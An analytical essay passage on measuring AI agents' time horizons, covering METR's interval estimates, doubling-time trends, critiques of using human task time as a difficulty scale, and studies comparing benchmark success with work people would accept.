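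Repeated runs on the same task also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. If the correlation between them were 0.5, six runs would provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model includes such a correlation, which reduces the weight of tasks with many runs. Treating all the runs as independent makes the interval much too narrow. Adding tasks would improve the estimate far more than adding runs on the same tasks, which would help little.

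### Wide intervals and the 16-hour ceiling

The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an 11-fold range, or about three and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about 14 months of progress.

The upper end is also 4.2 times the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, whereas the lower end is below the estimate by a factor of only 2.7. Failures on long tasks are the main evidence that a horizon is not even longer, and METR had few long tasks to test the model on. The problem grew with the next release, Claude Opus 4.6, for which Cotra gives a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That upper end is more than twice the length of the longest tasks in the set, so it comes entirely from extending the curve past them.

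Counting solved tasks avoids the curve. METR's set had 19 tasks with human times of more than eight hours, and according to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. These counts are less convenient than a single horizon, but they show that the model could do very long tasks, though often inconsistently. They still depend on the human times, which are guesses for many of these tasks.

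METR acknowledged the ceiling in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. If an AI passed every task in the set, the fit would give no upper limit, because a longer horizon would always match the results slightly better than a shorter one. An AI that fails only a handful of tasks gets an estimated horizon that depends on those few tasks and on whether their human times and scoring are right.

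The same thing has happened to another kind of horizon, which measures the tasks an AI can do without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached at least 98% accuracy on 10 of the 37 benchmarks used, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and that this made the S-shaped curve less appropriate.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's attempt to measure longer time horizons. Besides much longer tasks, they added more open-ended ones, some of which test judgment, according to Newsroom America.

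The human times for the new long tasks are estimates, which are hard to avoid because timing people is expensive. Four successful attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours. Sixteen such tasks would take as many hours as METR paid for in the entire original study, even if nobody failed. The new tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but measurements in that added range are only as accurate as the estimates.

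The best available figure for current models is still the horizon of one work week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra. Faisal also reports that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is a little over three times that of Opus 4.6, which came out in February. At the reported pace, horizons take about six months to grow that much, so the new figure is in line with the trend.

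To calculate a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The result depends on which models are included. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives the earlier values in this table.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run pace, as of August 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3 times |
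| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| As reported in November 2026 | about 110 days (3.6 months) | 10 times |

Newsroom America says METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. That is close to the 2025 pace, but the long-run doubling time was nearer seven months. Forecasts depend heavily on which pace is used. A month of work (167 hours) is about two doublings from a 40-hour horizon, which would take seven months at the latest pace and 14 at the long-run pace.

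METR's chart also leaves out some models. Before the update, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a published horizon. METR advises against treating the page as a complete record of the most capable systems.

### Equal multiples are not equal gains

The logistic curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results, replacing log₂(human time) with a spline, a smooth curve that could rise more steeply in some places than others but could never fall. All the AIs share the same spline, so it converts human time to difficulty for AI.

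The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a typical 25-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a typical 3-minute one. A small improvement can therefore move an AI's horizon across most of this range, making it several times longer. Nguyen and Fithian compare an AI with a 4-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon. The two AIs have similar chances of success on tasks of every length, while AIs whose horizons differ by the same factor elsewhere on the scale have much less similar chances.

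This describes METR's data better than the straight line does. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a fit to the other four. Their two new models were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. Some of these AIs' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals, which changes how to read progress in that period. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the refit hardly affects the horizons of the latest AIs it covers.

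There could be other flat stretches among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond the present range, and a model that assumes a straight line would not reveal a change. If tasks of one to five days turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a modest improvement would raise horizons from one day to five. If difficulty rose steeply there, horizons would seem to stall even though AI kept improving. The tasks METR added in November make it possible to look for such changes, if their estimated times are accurate enough.

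Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability as a score with no connection to minutes or hours. They used item response theory, the statistics that exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons match METR's less well. METR's method may therefore be measuring an AI's overall ability on the set of tasks and expressing it in hours.

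### A scale without equal steps

Lewis reaches a similar result by counting the tasks each AI completes. The logarithm of the time horizon rises almost linearly with the total score, and each doubling corresponds to about six percentage points. METR's chart shows exponential growth when the vertical axis is hours. When the axis is the share of tasks completed, the chart shows two roughly straight lines, the second steeper than the first. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, also rises roughly in a straight line.

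Lewis argues that nobody knows which of these pictures is right. Saying how fast AI is improving, or whether a new model is a big leap, requires an interval scale, on which equal steps always stand for equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale because a one-degree rise is the same amount of warming at any temperature. AI benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. A student who gets six answers out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

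Human time may not be an exception, even though hours are real units with a real zero. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with the difficulty of a task. A doctoral student in mathematics could quickly answer a question that would keep a less trained person busy for weeks, but few people would conclude that the student is a thousand times better at mathematics. If Lewis is right, time horizons could be growing exponentially because of how people slow down on hard tasks, while AI ability improves at a steady rate.

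Treating hours as units of capability also has strange consequences. In the figures Lewis uses, the horizon grew from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than the whole horizon of Opus 4.5, so one version update would count as more progress than the entire earlier history of AI. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 makes this an extreme case, but when anything doubles regularly, each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. Computer memory grows this way too, but that doesn't seem strange because people don't assume that a computer with twice the memory is twice as good.

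METR's case for the chart rests mainly on its trend. An exponential curve fits the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does, and METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, where the horizons themselves are very different. This is good evidence that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured in human time, has kept doubling, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it. But it doesn't resolve Lewis's objection, because it doesn't show how much better an AI becomes with each doubling. METR's data can support the claim that GPT-6 Astra completes tasks about three times as long as Opus 4.6 did, but not the claim that it is three times as capable.

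### How few tasks drive the plot

A more practical complaint is that the newest horizons depend on very few tasks. A commenter in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a LessWrong forum discussion, points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range where most of 2025's progress took place. Many were about cybersecurity, so a company could have raised its model's horizon by training on cybersecurity competitions and machine-learning code.

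Suppose the invented AI passes seven of 14 tasks in such a small group, all of which take people 128 minutes, and an update lets it pass nine. Its log-odds on these tasks rise from 0 to 0.59. If b stays at 0.6 and no other tasks count, its 50% horizon almost doubles, to more than four hours. In practice, the other tasks in the set also affect the curve, so the horizon rises less. By Lewis's rule of six percentage points, a doubling takes about 14 more passes among 228 equally weighted tasks. Still, a few similar tasks can change the order of two models with similar horizons.

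The long-run trend is a much better answer to this complaint than to Lewis's. From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-6 Astra, horizons have doubled about 16 times, so an error of one doubling in the latest horizon changes the average pace only slightly. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moves by less than 10% when the human times change, which also supports METR here, although that check covered the human times and not the choice of tasks.

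Recent changes in pace are far less certain. Lewis offers another explanation for the apparent acceleration in 2024, that AI systems were moving from METR's single-step tasks to its multi-step ones. The shortest quarter of the tasks are single steps, and most of the others require many steps in a row. An AI that improves from 90% to 95% on a single step goes from 35% to 60% on a task with ten such steps. The same improvement therefore raises the score much faster on the longer tasks, so steady progress would look like a sudden acceleration. Lewis sees signs of a similar effect in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would mean that the two measures do not independently confirm the acceleration. But models trained to reason at length also appeared in 2024, so a real acceleration remains possible.

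The 3.6-month doubling time is uncertain too. Suppose METR had calculated it from one year of models. The doubling time would be just over five months if the horizon at the end of that year were really half as long as measured, and 2.8 months if it were twice as long.

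## Testing whether human time predicts AI success

A time horizon is only meaningful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. If an AI did equally well on ten-minute and ten-hour tasks, no task length would mark the limit of what it can do. On METR's software tasks, AI success generally falls as human time rises, although it stays roughly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This pattern may not hold for other kinds of work, and the time horizon alone wouldn't reveal that, because the calculation produces a number of hours even where length hardly matters.

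### Why longer tasks could be harder

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has a simple explanation. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task that takes people a time t is:

success = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. If h is this 50% horizon, the agent completes a fraction 2^(−t/h) of tasks of length t, so its 80% horizon is about 0.32h and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of h.

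A constant failure rate would make sense if a long task were a chain of steps and a mistake in any of them ruined the result. An agent that gets each ten-minute step right 89% of the time has a 50% chance of getting six in a row right and a 25% chance of getting twelve. This also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't complete a two-day task just by doing that twice. If it succeeds on each day half the time, it succeeds on both days only a quarter of the time.

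The data fit this formula only roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15, a ratio of 0.25. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where a constant rate predicts about three. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a more general curve, the Weibull:

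success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's original formula. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. A k of 0.6 puts the 80% horizon at about 0.15h. Compared with a constant rate, a k below 1 means more successes on tasks much longer than the horizon and more failures on tasks much shorter than it. The estimate for people was even lower, at 0.37.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape as a falling failure rate would. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. It completes about 55% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 55% at one hour would give only 9% at four,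 so the failure rate appears to fall although it is constant within every task.

Zhao also tested whether the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments with two AI models, Zhao gave the models a shorter and a longer version of the same problem. In all four, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of data the models had to handle. Long tasks can therefore be harder both because they have more steps and because each step is harder when there is more to keep track of.

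### Why they might not be

Some work takes people a long time only because there is a lot of it. A clerk might need two days to check 5,000 invoices for duplicate numbers, while an AI can write a short program that does it in seconds. Other work can take a long time because people have to look things up first. Someone who has never exported cheese to Japan might spend an afternoon finding out which certificates are required, while a model may have learned this in training. Tasks that rely on perception are often quick for people but hard for AI. People can see at a glance whether a sofa will fit through a door, and Ord lists simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics among the quick human tasks that AI systems could not do in 2025.

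The 2025 essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* raises a more basic doubt about using time to measure difficulty. Claude Shannon needed about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to call the voyage three fifths as hard. Digging a canal by hand, persuading a head of state to end a war and discovering the laws of electromagnetism are difficult in different ways, and hours don't put them on a common scale. The essay adds that benchmarks favor tasks with precise, automatically checkable goals, which are also the easiest tasks for companies to train AI to do.

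A commenter replied that METR's case relies on an observed trend and needs no theory of difficulty. This is a fair defense of the software measurements. A time horizon requires only that AI fail more often on the longer tasks in a particular set, which anyone with the data can check. Human time doesn't have to measure difficulty in general. But the trend is good evidence only for the kinds of task in which people have observed it. The Shannon and Amundsen example is a good reason to run a new test before applying a software horizon to scientific discovery or diplomacy.

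### Programming and mathematics

Human time predicts AI success best in programming and mathematics. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard each of METR's original 170 tasks is for AI solely from which models passed it, then compared these estimates with the human times. The logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in estimated difficulty (R² = 0.81).

The match is so close partly because the tasks take anywhere from seconds to many hours. Similarly, age predicts height very well across a whole school, but much less well within one class. Liu and colleagues also predicted human times on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, from how difficult the puzzles were for AI, and R² was only 0.45. Even so, 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual time. They left out puzzles that no model had solved, so these results are weak evidence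 about the hardest ones.

Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems meant to be solved with the help of programming, provides a separate test. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analyzed 3,840 attempts by AI systems on 50 of its problems. They defined human time as the geometric mean of the five fastest human solvers' times. AI success fell as human time rose, and Ord's original formula fitted moderately well. When they grouped problems with similar human times, the median R² was 0.92 across the 22 AI setups with the most data. Grouping averages out differences between individual problems, so human time predicts success on a single problem less accurately than it predicts the group averages.

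The best AI systems in April 2026 had 50% horizons of about 2.5 to 4.3 hours on these problems. These horizons are hard to compare with METR's because the five fastest people on a site full of enthusiasts are far quicker than a typical professional. Holmes and Schmitt also counted how much text the models generated for each correct answer. On problems that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time, doubling the human time raised this amount by only about 56%. Human time therefore predicted both the AI's success and how much text it generated.

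### Computer use, video and freelance prices

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared time horizons across nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where an AI operates websites and desktop programs much as a person would. At that ratio, a model with a 100-minute horizon in software would have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes in computer use. Horizons in computer use were doubling about as fast as in software. Self-driving horizons, which were measured by a different method, took about 20 months to double.

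To test whether human time predicts AI success, METR used the slope of the success curve, b in the log-odds formula. It left a benchmark out of the main comparison if b was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. On METR's own tasks, b averages about 0.6, so doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

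For visual computer use, however, METR had only each model's overall score. One score can't determine both a horizon and a slope, so METR assumed that the slope, b, was 0.6. Models were clearly much worse at computer use, but the estimated 40- to 100-fold gap in time horizon depends on the assumption that difficulty rises with task length as steeply as it does for software tasks.

Human time was a poor predictor of AI success in video understanding. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that answering a question about a long video takes hardly more steps than answering one about a short video. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of length, it also ran a small model, GPT-4o-mini,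 on 3,000 questions for which the length of the relevant segments was known. Success fell by less than one percentage point per doubling of that length, and the data were consistent with no fall.

The length of a video is not the time a person needs to answer a question about it, because people can skip through. These results mainly show that a convenient substitute for human time may not work. Price is another substitute, since one would expect expensive jobs to be longer and harder. METR tested this on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with the prices clients paid, and found no significant relation between a job's price and the success of OpenAI's o1. This surprised METR, because the jobs seem to require similar skills to other software benchmarks where length does predict success. Anyone who estimated human time by dividing a job's price by an hourly rate would have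 got a meaningless horizon.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) provides better evidence on computer use. The benchmark, by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 long tasks. One is to file an expense claim using receipts from an inbox, charges from a bank's website and details from an earlier report, while new emails arrive. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in tests from mid-2026, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

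Models succeeded less often on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks between 137 and 163 minutes, and the models that XLANG Lab compared by length completed none of the longer ones. But since success was far below 50% even on the shortest tasks, a 50% horizon could only be estimated by extending the curve to even shorter tasks. By contrast, Opus 4.6, which predates both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks.

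Short tasks were also surprisingly hard for the agents. Judged by average partial scores, only 11% of the tasks that take people less than 30 minutes were easy, and 44% were hard. These percentages are about one ninth and four ninths, so the group may contain as few as nine tasks, and the exact shares mean little. The failures are more informative. In one booking task, an advertisement drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but the agent works from a screenshot, and the close button has moved by the time it clicks. XLANG Lab concludes that trends in time horizons transfer only partially from software to general computer use.

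### Six thousand office tasks and a nearly flat curve

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech research group, is the largest test outside software. The researchers started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, and GPT-5 to turn each task into concrete examples of about 150 words. Each example had to contain all the information needed and require only a written answer.

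The results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. For each example, five of 41 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them, and said how long the task would take a person. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without changes. Mertens and colleagues kept more than 60,000 ratings after discarding about 43% of the original data for poor quality.

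The models' answers reached at least a 7 in 60% of cases. Longer tasks had lower success rates, but only slightly, with a drop of about 6.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length. The fitted curve for all models together is:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀(human time in minutes)

With time in minutes, the formula gives a 60% success rate for the median task, which takes a human 2 hours 45 minutes. That rate matches the observed average. The formula gives 65% for a half-hour task and 54% for a 25-hour task, and four fifths of the examples lie between those lengths.

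Nothing prevents anyone from calculating time horizons from this formula. For a 50% success rate:

0 = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀(t), so log₁₀(t) = 3.78 and t is about 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours

The table compares the results with those of the invented AI from the last section, which has a slope typical of METR's tasks.

| Success rate | Horizon on the office tasks | Horizon of the invented AI |
|---|---|---|
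| 40% | 3,170 h | 3 h 24 min |
| 50% | 100 h | 2 h 8 min |
| 60% | 3 h 9 min | 1 h 20 min |
| 70% | 4 min | 48 min |
| 80% | 2.6 s | 26 min |

The same sound data can support a time horizon for language models in office work of either 100 hours or under three seconds, depending on the required success rate. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 100,000 because the curve is so flat that a small change in the required success rate greatly changes the time horizon. The shorter estimate, which requires 80% success, is also far below the length of nearly all the tasks in the study.

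The horizon also depends on the standard of quality. Raters gave 60% of answers a 7 or more, but only 49.7% an 8 or more, meaning at least as good as an average worker's. Raising the pass mark from 7 to 8 lowers the 50% horizon from 100 hours to 2 hours 36 minutes. If only a 9 counts, the horizon is a fifth of a second.

Doubling times can also mislead when success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the length of task leading models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which looks faster than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. But the models' success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If success had fallen as steeply with task length as it does on METR's tasks, the same yearly gain in log-odds would have doubled the task length about every year and a half. Mertens and colleagues warn about this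 and prefer to report the change in success rates. On tasks of about an hour and a half, these rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

The models in the study are now more than a year old, so success rates are probably higher today, but the slope may well be just as flat. Leading models from 2023–2024 and from 2025 had nearly identical slopes, at −0.27 and −0.28, and newer models did better by about the same amount on tasks of every length.

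### Why the study and METR disagree

Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data in the same way and got a slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, four times as steep as the slope from their own data. The gap may be wider for single models, because METR's average b of 0.6 per doubling equals about 2 per tenfold increase.

Neither METR's very short tasks nor the mixing of weak and strong models explains why METR's curve is steeper than those of Mertens and colleagues. METR's set includes tasks of a few seconds that models almost always complete, but leaving out the shortest tasks changes its slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Mixing models can flatten a curve, but Mertens and colleagues found few steep curves even when they fitted each model separately.

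Occupation explains little. In 11 of the 22 groups of occupations, including legal work and nursing, the slope can't be distinguished from zero. The slope for computing and mathematical jobs is −0.29, almost the same as for all jobs together, so length doesn't seem to matter more in programming as a field. The form of the tasks is therefore a more likely cause than the field.

METR's agents work in a computer environment, where they have to find information, run programs and deal with the results of earlier steps. The models in the MIT study received everything they needed in a paragraph and answered once. Suppose a manager says that planning an office move takes 20 hours. Most of that time may go into measuring rooms, collecting quotes and asking people what they need. If the paragraph already contains this information, the model only has to write the plan, which may be barely harder than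 writing up a two-hour task. Ord's explanation of why longer tasks are harder also wouldn't apply, because it depends on a long chain of steps.

The raters estimated the durations themselves, usually after reading the AI's answers. Random errors in these estimates would flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs. That seems too large, because METR's experts were within a factor of four in about 80% of cases, which suggests a typical error of about a factor of two. Ordinary workers may estimate less accurately, but errors in the durations probably explain only part of the difference between the slopes.

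Errors in the ratings could matter as much. Mertens and colleagues expect them to have little effect on the estimates, but random mistakes in a yes-or-no outcome also flatten a curve. If the true success rate fell from 90% on short tasks to 30% on long ones, and raters accepted 70% of good answers and 45% of bad ones, the measured rate would fall only from 67.5% to 52.5%, a drop of 15 points instead of 60. Judging a plan for a 20-hour project in a few minutes is hard, and raters could easily give a 7 to a plausible answer with a hidden flaw. METR's automatic tests avoid errors caused by hurried reading, though they make other mistakes.

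To separate these causes, someone would have to time people on a sample of the office tasks and have several experts check each answer carefully. Until then, the study is good evidence that language models produce acceptable-looking answers at similar rates for short and long self-contained written tasks, but not that length stops mattering when an AI must do the whole job.

### Checking a new field

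It helps to sort the test tasks by human time and compare success rates before quoting a time horizon in a new field. Suppose a firm tests an AI on insurance claims and press releases, with three groups of tasks in each.

| Human time | Claims completed | Press releases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 min | 80% | 60% |
| 1 h 20 min | 50% | 55% |
| 5 h 20 min | 20% | 50% |

Tasks in each group take four times as long as those in the group before, which is two doublings. For claims, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to −1.39 over four doublings, so b is about 0.7, and a 50% horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes is a reasonable summary. For press releases, b is only 0.1, and the 50% horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes. That is four times as long as for claims, even though the AI does worse on short press releases than on short claims. The firm should report the three success rates for press releases instead of a horizon.

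With 30 tasks in each group, the firm could be fairly confident that the slope for claims is above METR's limit of 0.25, but not that the slope for press releases is below it, because each success rate could easily be off by 15 percentage points or more. The limit is also lenient. At a slope of 0.25, the 80% horizon is 47 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so if a slope only just passes, both horizons should be reported. Nguyen and Fithian suggest a stricter standard, under which human time must account for at least about half of the variation in how difficult tasks are for AI.

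The overall slope can be acceptable even when there is a flat stretch near the horizon. In a flat stretch, AIs with very different horizons can have similar success rates, as some do on METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's difficulty for AI against its human time, and comparing AIs at fixed task lengths.

The human times also have to come from people. Liu and colleagues' method can predict these times from the models' results, which is useful where the relation between time and difficulty is already known. It can't test that relation in a new field, because its predictions assume the relation holds.

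The check needs repeating as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, METR found that human time seemed to predict the older GPT-4 Turbo's results well but the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro's only weakly. Once a model answers nearly all the questions correctly, its remaining failures may have more to do with ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys than with how long the questions take people.

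## From passing a test to work that people accept

METR uses a scoring program to decide whether an AI has completed a task. In a job, a colleague or customer decides, and they care about more than a program can check. The same model can therefore have a much shorter time horizon at work than on a benchmark, even in software, where how long a task takes people predicts AI success well.

### How test tasks differ from jobs

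METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, and calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work. Kwa and colleagues list five differences. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgments. No task involves other people or other AI agents. Few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize a single mistake. The task environment mostly stays the same unless the AI changes it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* begins its attack on the whole chart with these differences.

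Suppose a shop asks an engineer to make its checkout page faster. The engineer has to find out which customers are complaining, learn that the finance team runs its reports from the same database every evening, and avoid a payment module that another team is rewriting. Whoever wrote a benchmark version of this job would already have done much of the engineer's work by naming the slow function, supplying sample data and deciding to pass any solution that runs in under 200 milliseconds.

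*Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Epoch AI, 2025) uses email as an example. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and models write them well, yet people still write their own. To answer an email about a possible job, an AI would have to know whether the person wants the job and when they are free, though access to a calendar would tell it the latter. Other emails follow up on conversations that the AI never heard, and giving it that context could mean recording much of people's working lives. Epoch AI also argues that an AI able to do every one-second task could not run the economy even if someone split all work into one-second pieces, because the pieces would depend on each other and it would be hard to tell which one had caused a bad result.

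Test tasks also resemble the tasks on which companies train their models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, it has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because programs can check the answers. The method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

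Some test tasks may have been in the training data. Most of METR's original tasks come from a collection called HCAST. Witkin checked 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's set and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public task descriptions. A model that has seen a solution may pass without being able to do similar work. This is a reason to doubt results on individual tasks, but Witkin doesn't measure how much it raised any model's score.

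### Messier tasks in METR's own set

Messy tasks have unclear goals, lack information, involve other people or have no automatic check of success. Kwa and colleagues scored METR's tasks of a minute or longer on 16 such factors, one point each. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

AI systems did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, with success rates falling about eight percentage points for each extra point of messiness. This estimate can't describe most real work. Extending it from a typical METR task to a research paper with 12 messiness points would subtract about 70 percentage points, which would push most success rates below zero.

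Witkin points out that no model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks METR should have made this its main result. The figure usefully qualifies the headline result, but it dates from March 2025 and doesn't separate the effect of messiness from that of task length. Even the messier half was fairly clean compared with the tasks in a real job. Kwa and colleagues found that success had been rising at a similar pace in both halves, which matters for whether performance on real work will follow the benchmark trend.

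### Code that passes its tests

Open-source software is a good place to test whether people would accept AI work, because maintainers already review every proposed change and either merge it into the project or ask for improvements. Holistic scoring means judging, as maintainers do, whether the work is usable as a whole, while automatic scoring only checks whether it passes predefined tests.

METR (2025) compared test results with manual review on 18 issues from two large projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, which has 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, which has 100,000. Human maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues, and METR ran the original developers' tests on its code and reviewed the code by hand.

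The agent passed the tests on 38% of the 18 issues, or about seven. That is close to the 44% expected for a 1.3-hour task, given the agent's time horizon of 59 minutes and a success curve with a typical slope. But none of the passing code was ready to merge. It often did the main job but fell short on test coverage, formatting or code quality. The sample is small. Even if a third of such solutions were acceptable, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the seven was.

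METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used a much larger sample. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore scored the agents relative to that rate. If maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's changes, half the human rate, its adjusted score would be 50%.

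Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across all the changes, the adjusted scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. On a success curve with a typical slope, a drop in the success rate from 74% to 50% divides the horizon by 3.3.

In both studies, the agents got no feedback from reviewers. The rejections are good evidence that an automatic score overstates how much unassisted work people would accept, but METR does not present them as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. A human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and try again, and an agent that forgot the documentation might need only one more sentence of instruction. Each extra round of comments does use human time, however.

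### Tests of judgment

Programming at least has automated tests, but nobody has written such tests for some AI research tasks. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes two examples. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

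Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. This rating is hard to reconcile with a count of zero useful designs unless a design can clear METR's bar without being useful. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

Giving the same task to skilled newcomers would make the zero easier to interpret. They might also propose nothing useful on the first try, because they don't know which evaluations METR already has and which it needs, as its researchers do. If a third of the newcomers' designs were useful, a zero for AI would show a large gap between AI and skilled newcomers. If almost none were, the test would mainly show how much the work depends on knowing METR.

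These ratings can't be converted into a time horizon either, because a rating of "borderline" does not give a success rate at a known task length. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026) went further and tested agents on whole research questions. The teams behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down the questions their papers set out to answer, and leading AI agents tried to answer them, with thousands of dollars to spend on running models. The agents had to choose for themselves which ideas to test and when to give one up. Using unpublished work kept the solutions out of the agents' training data. The result was negative, but two papers are too few to estimate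 how often agents would succeed across AI research.

### Tests on paid work

Two benchmarks from 2025 use work that professionals had done for a living. For OpenAI's *GDPval*, experienced people in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks took people about seven hours on average. Other experts compared the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated the best model's work, from Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI had reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

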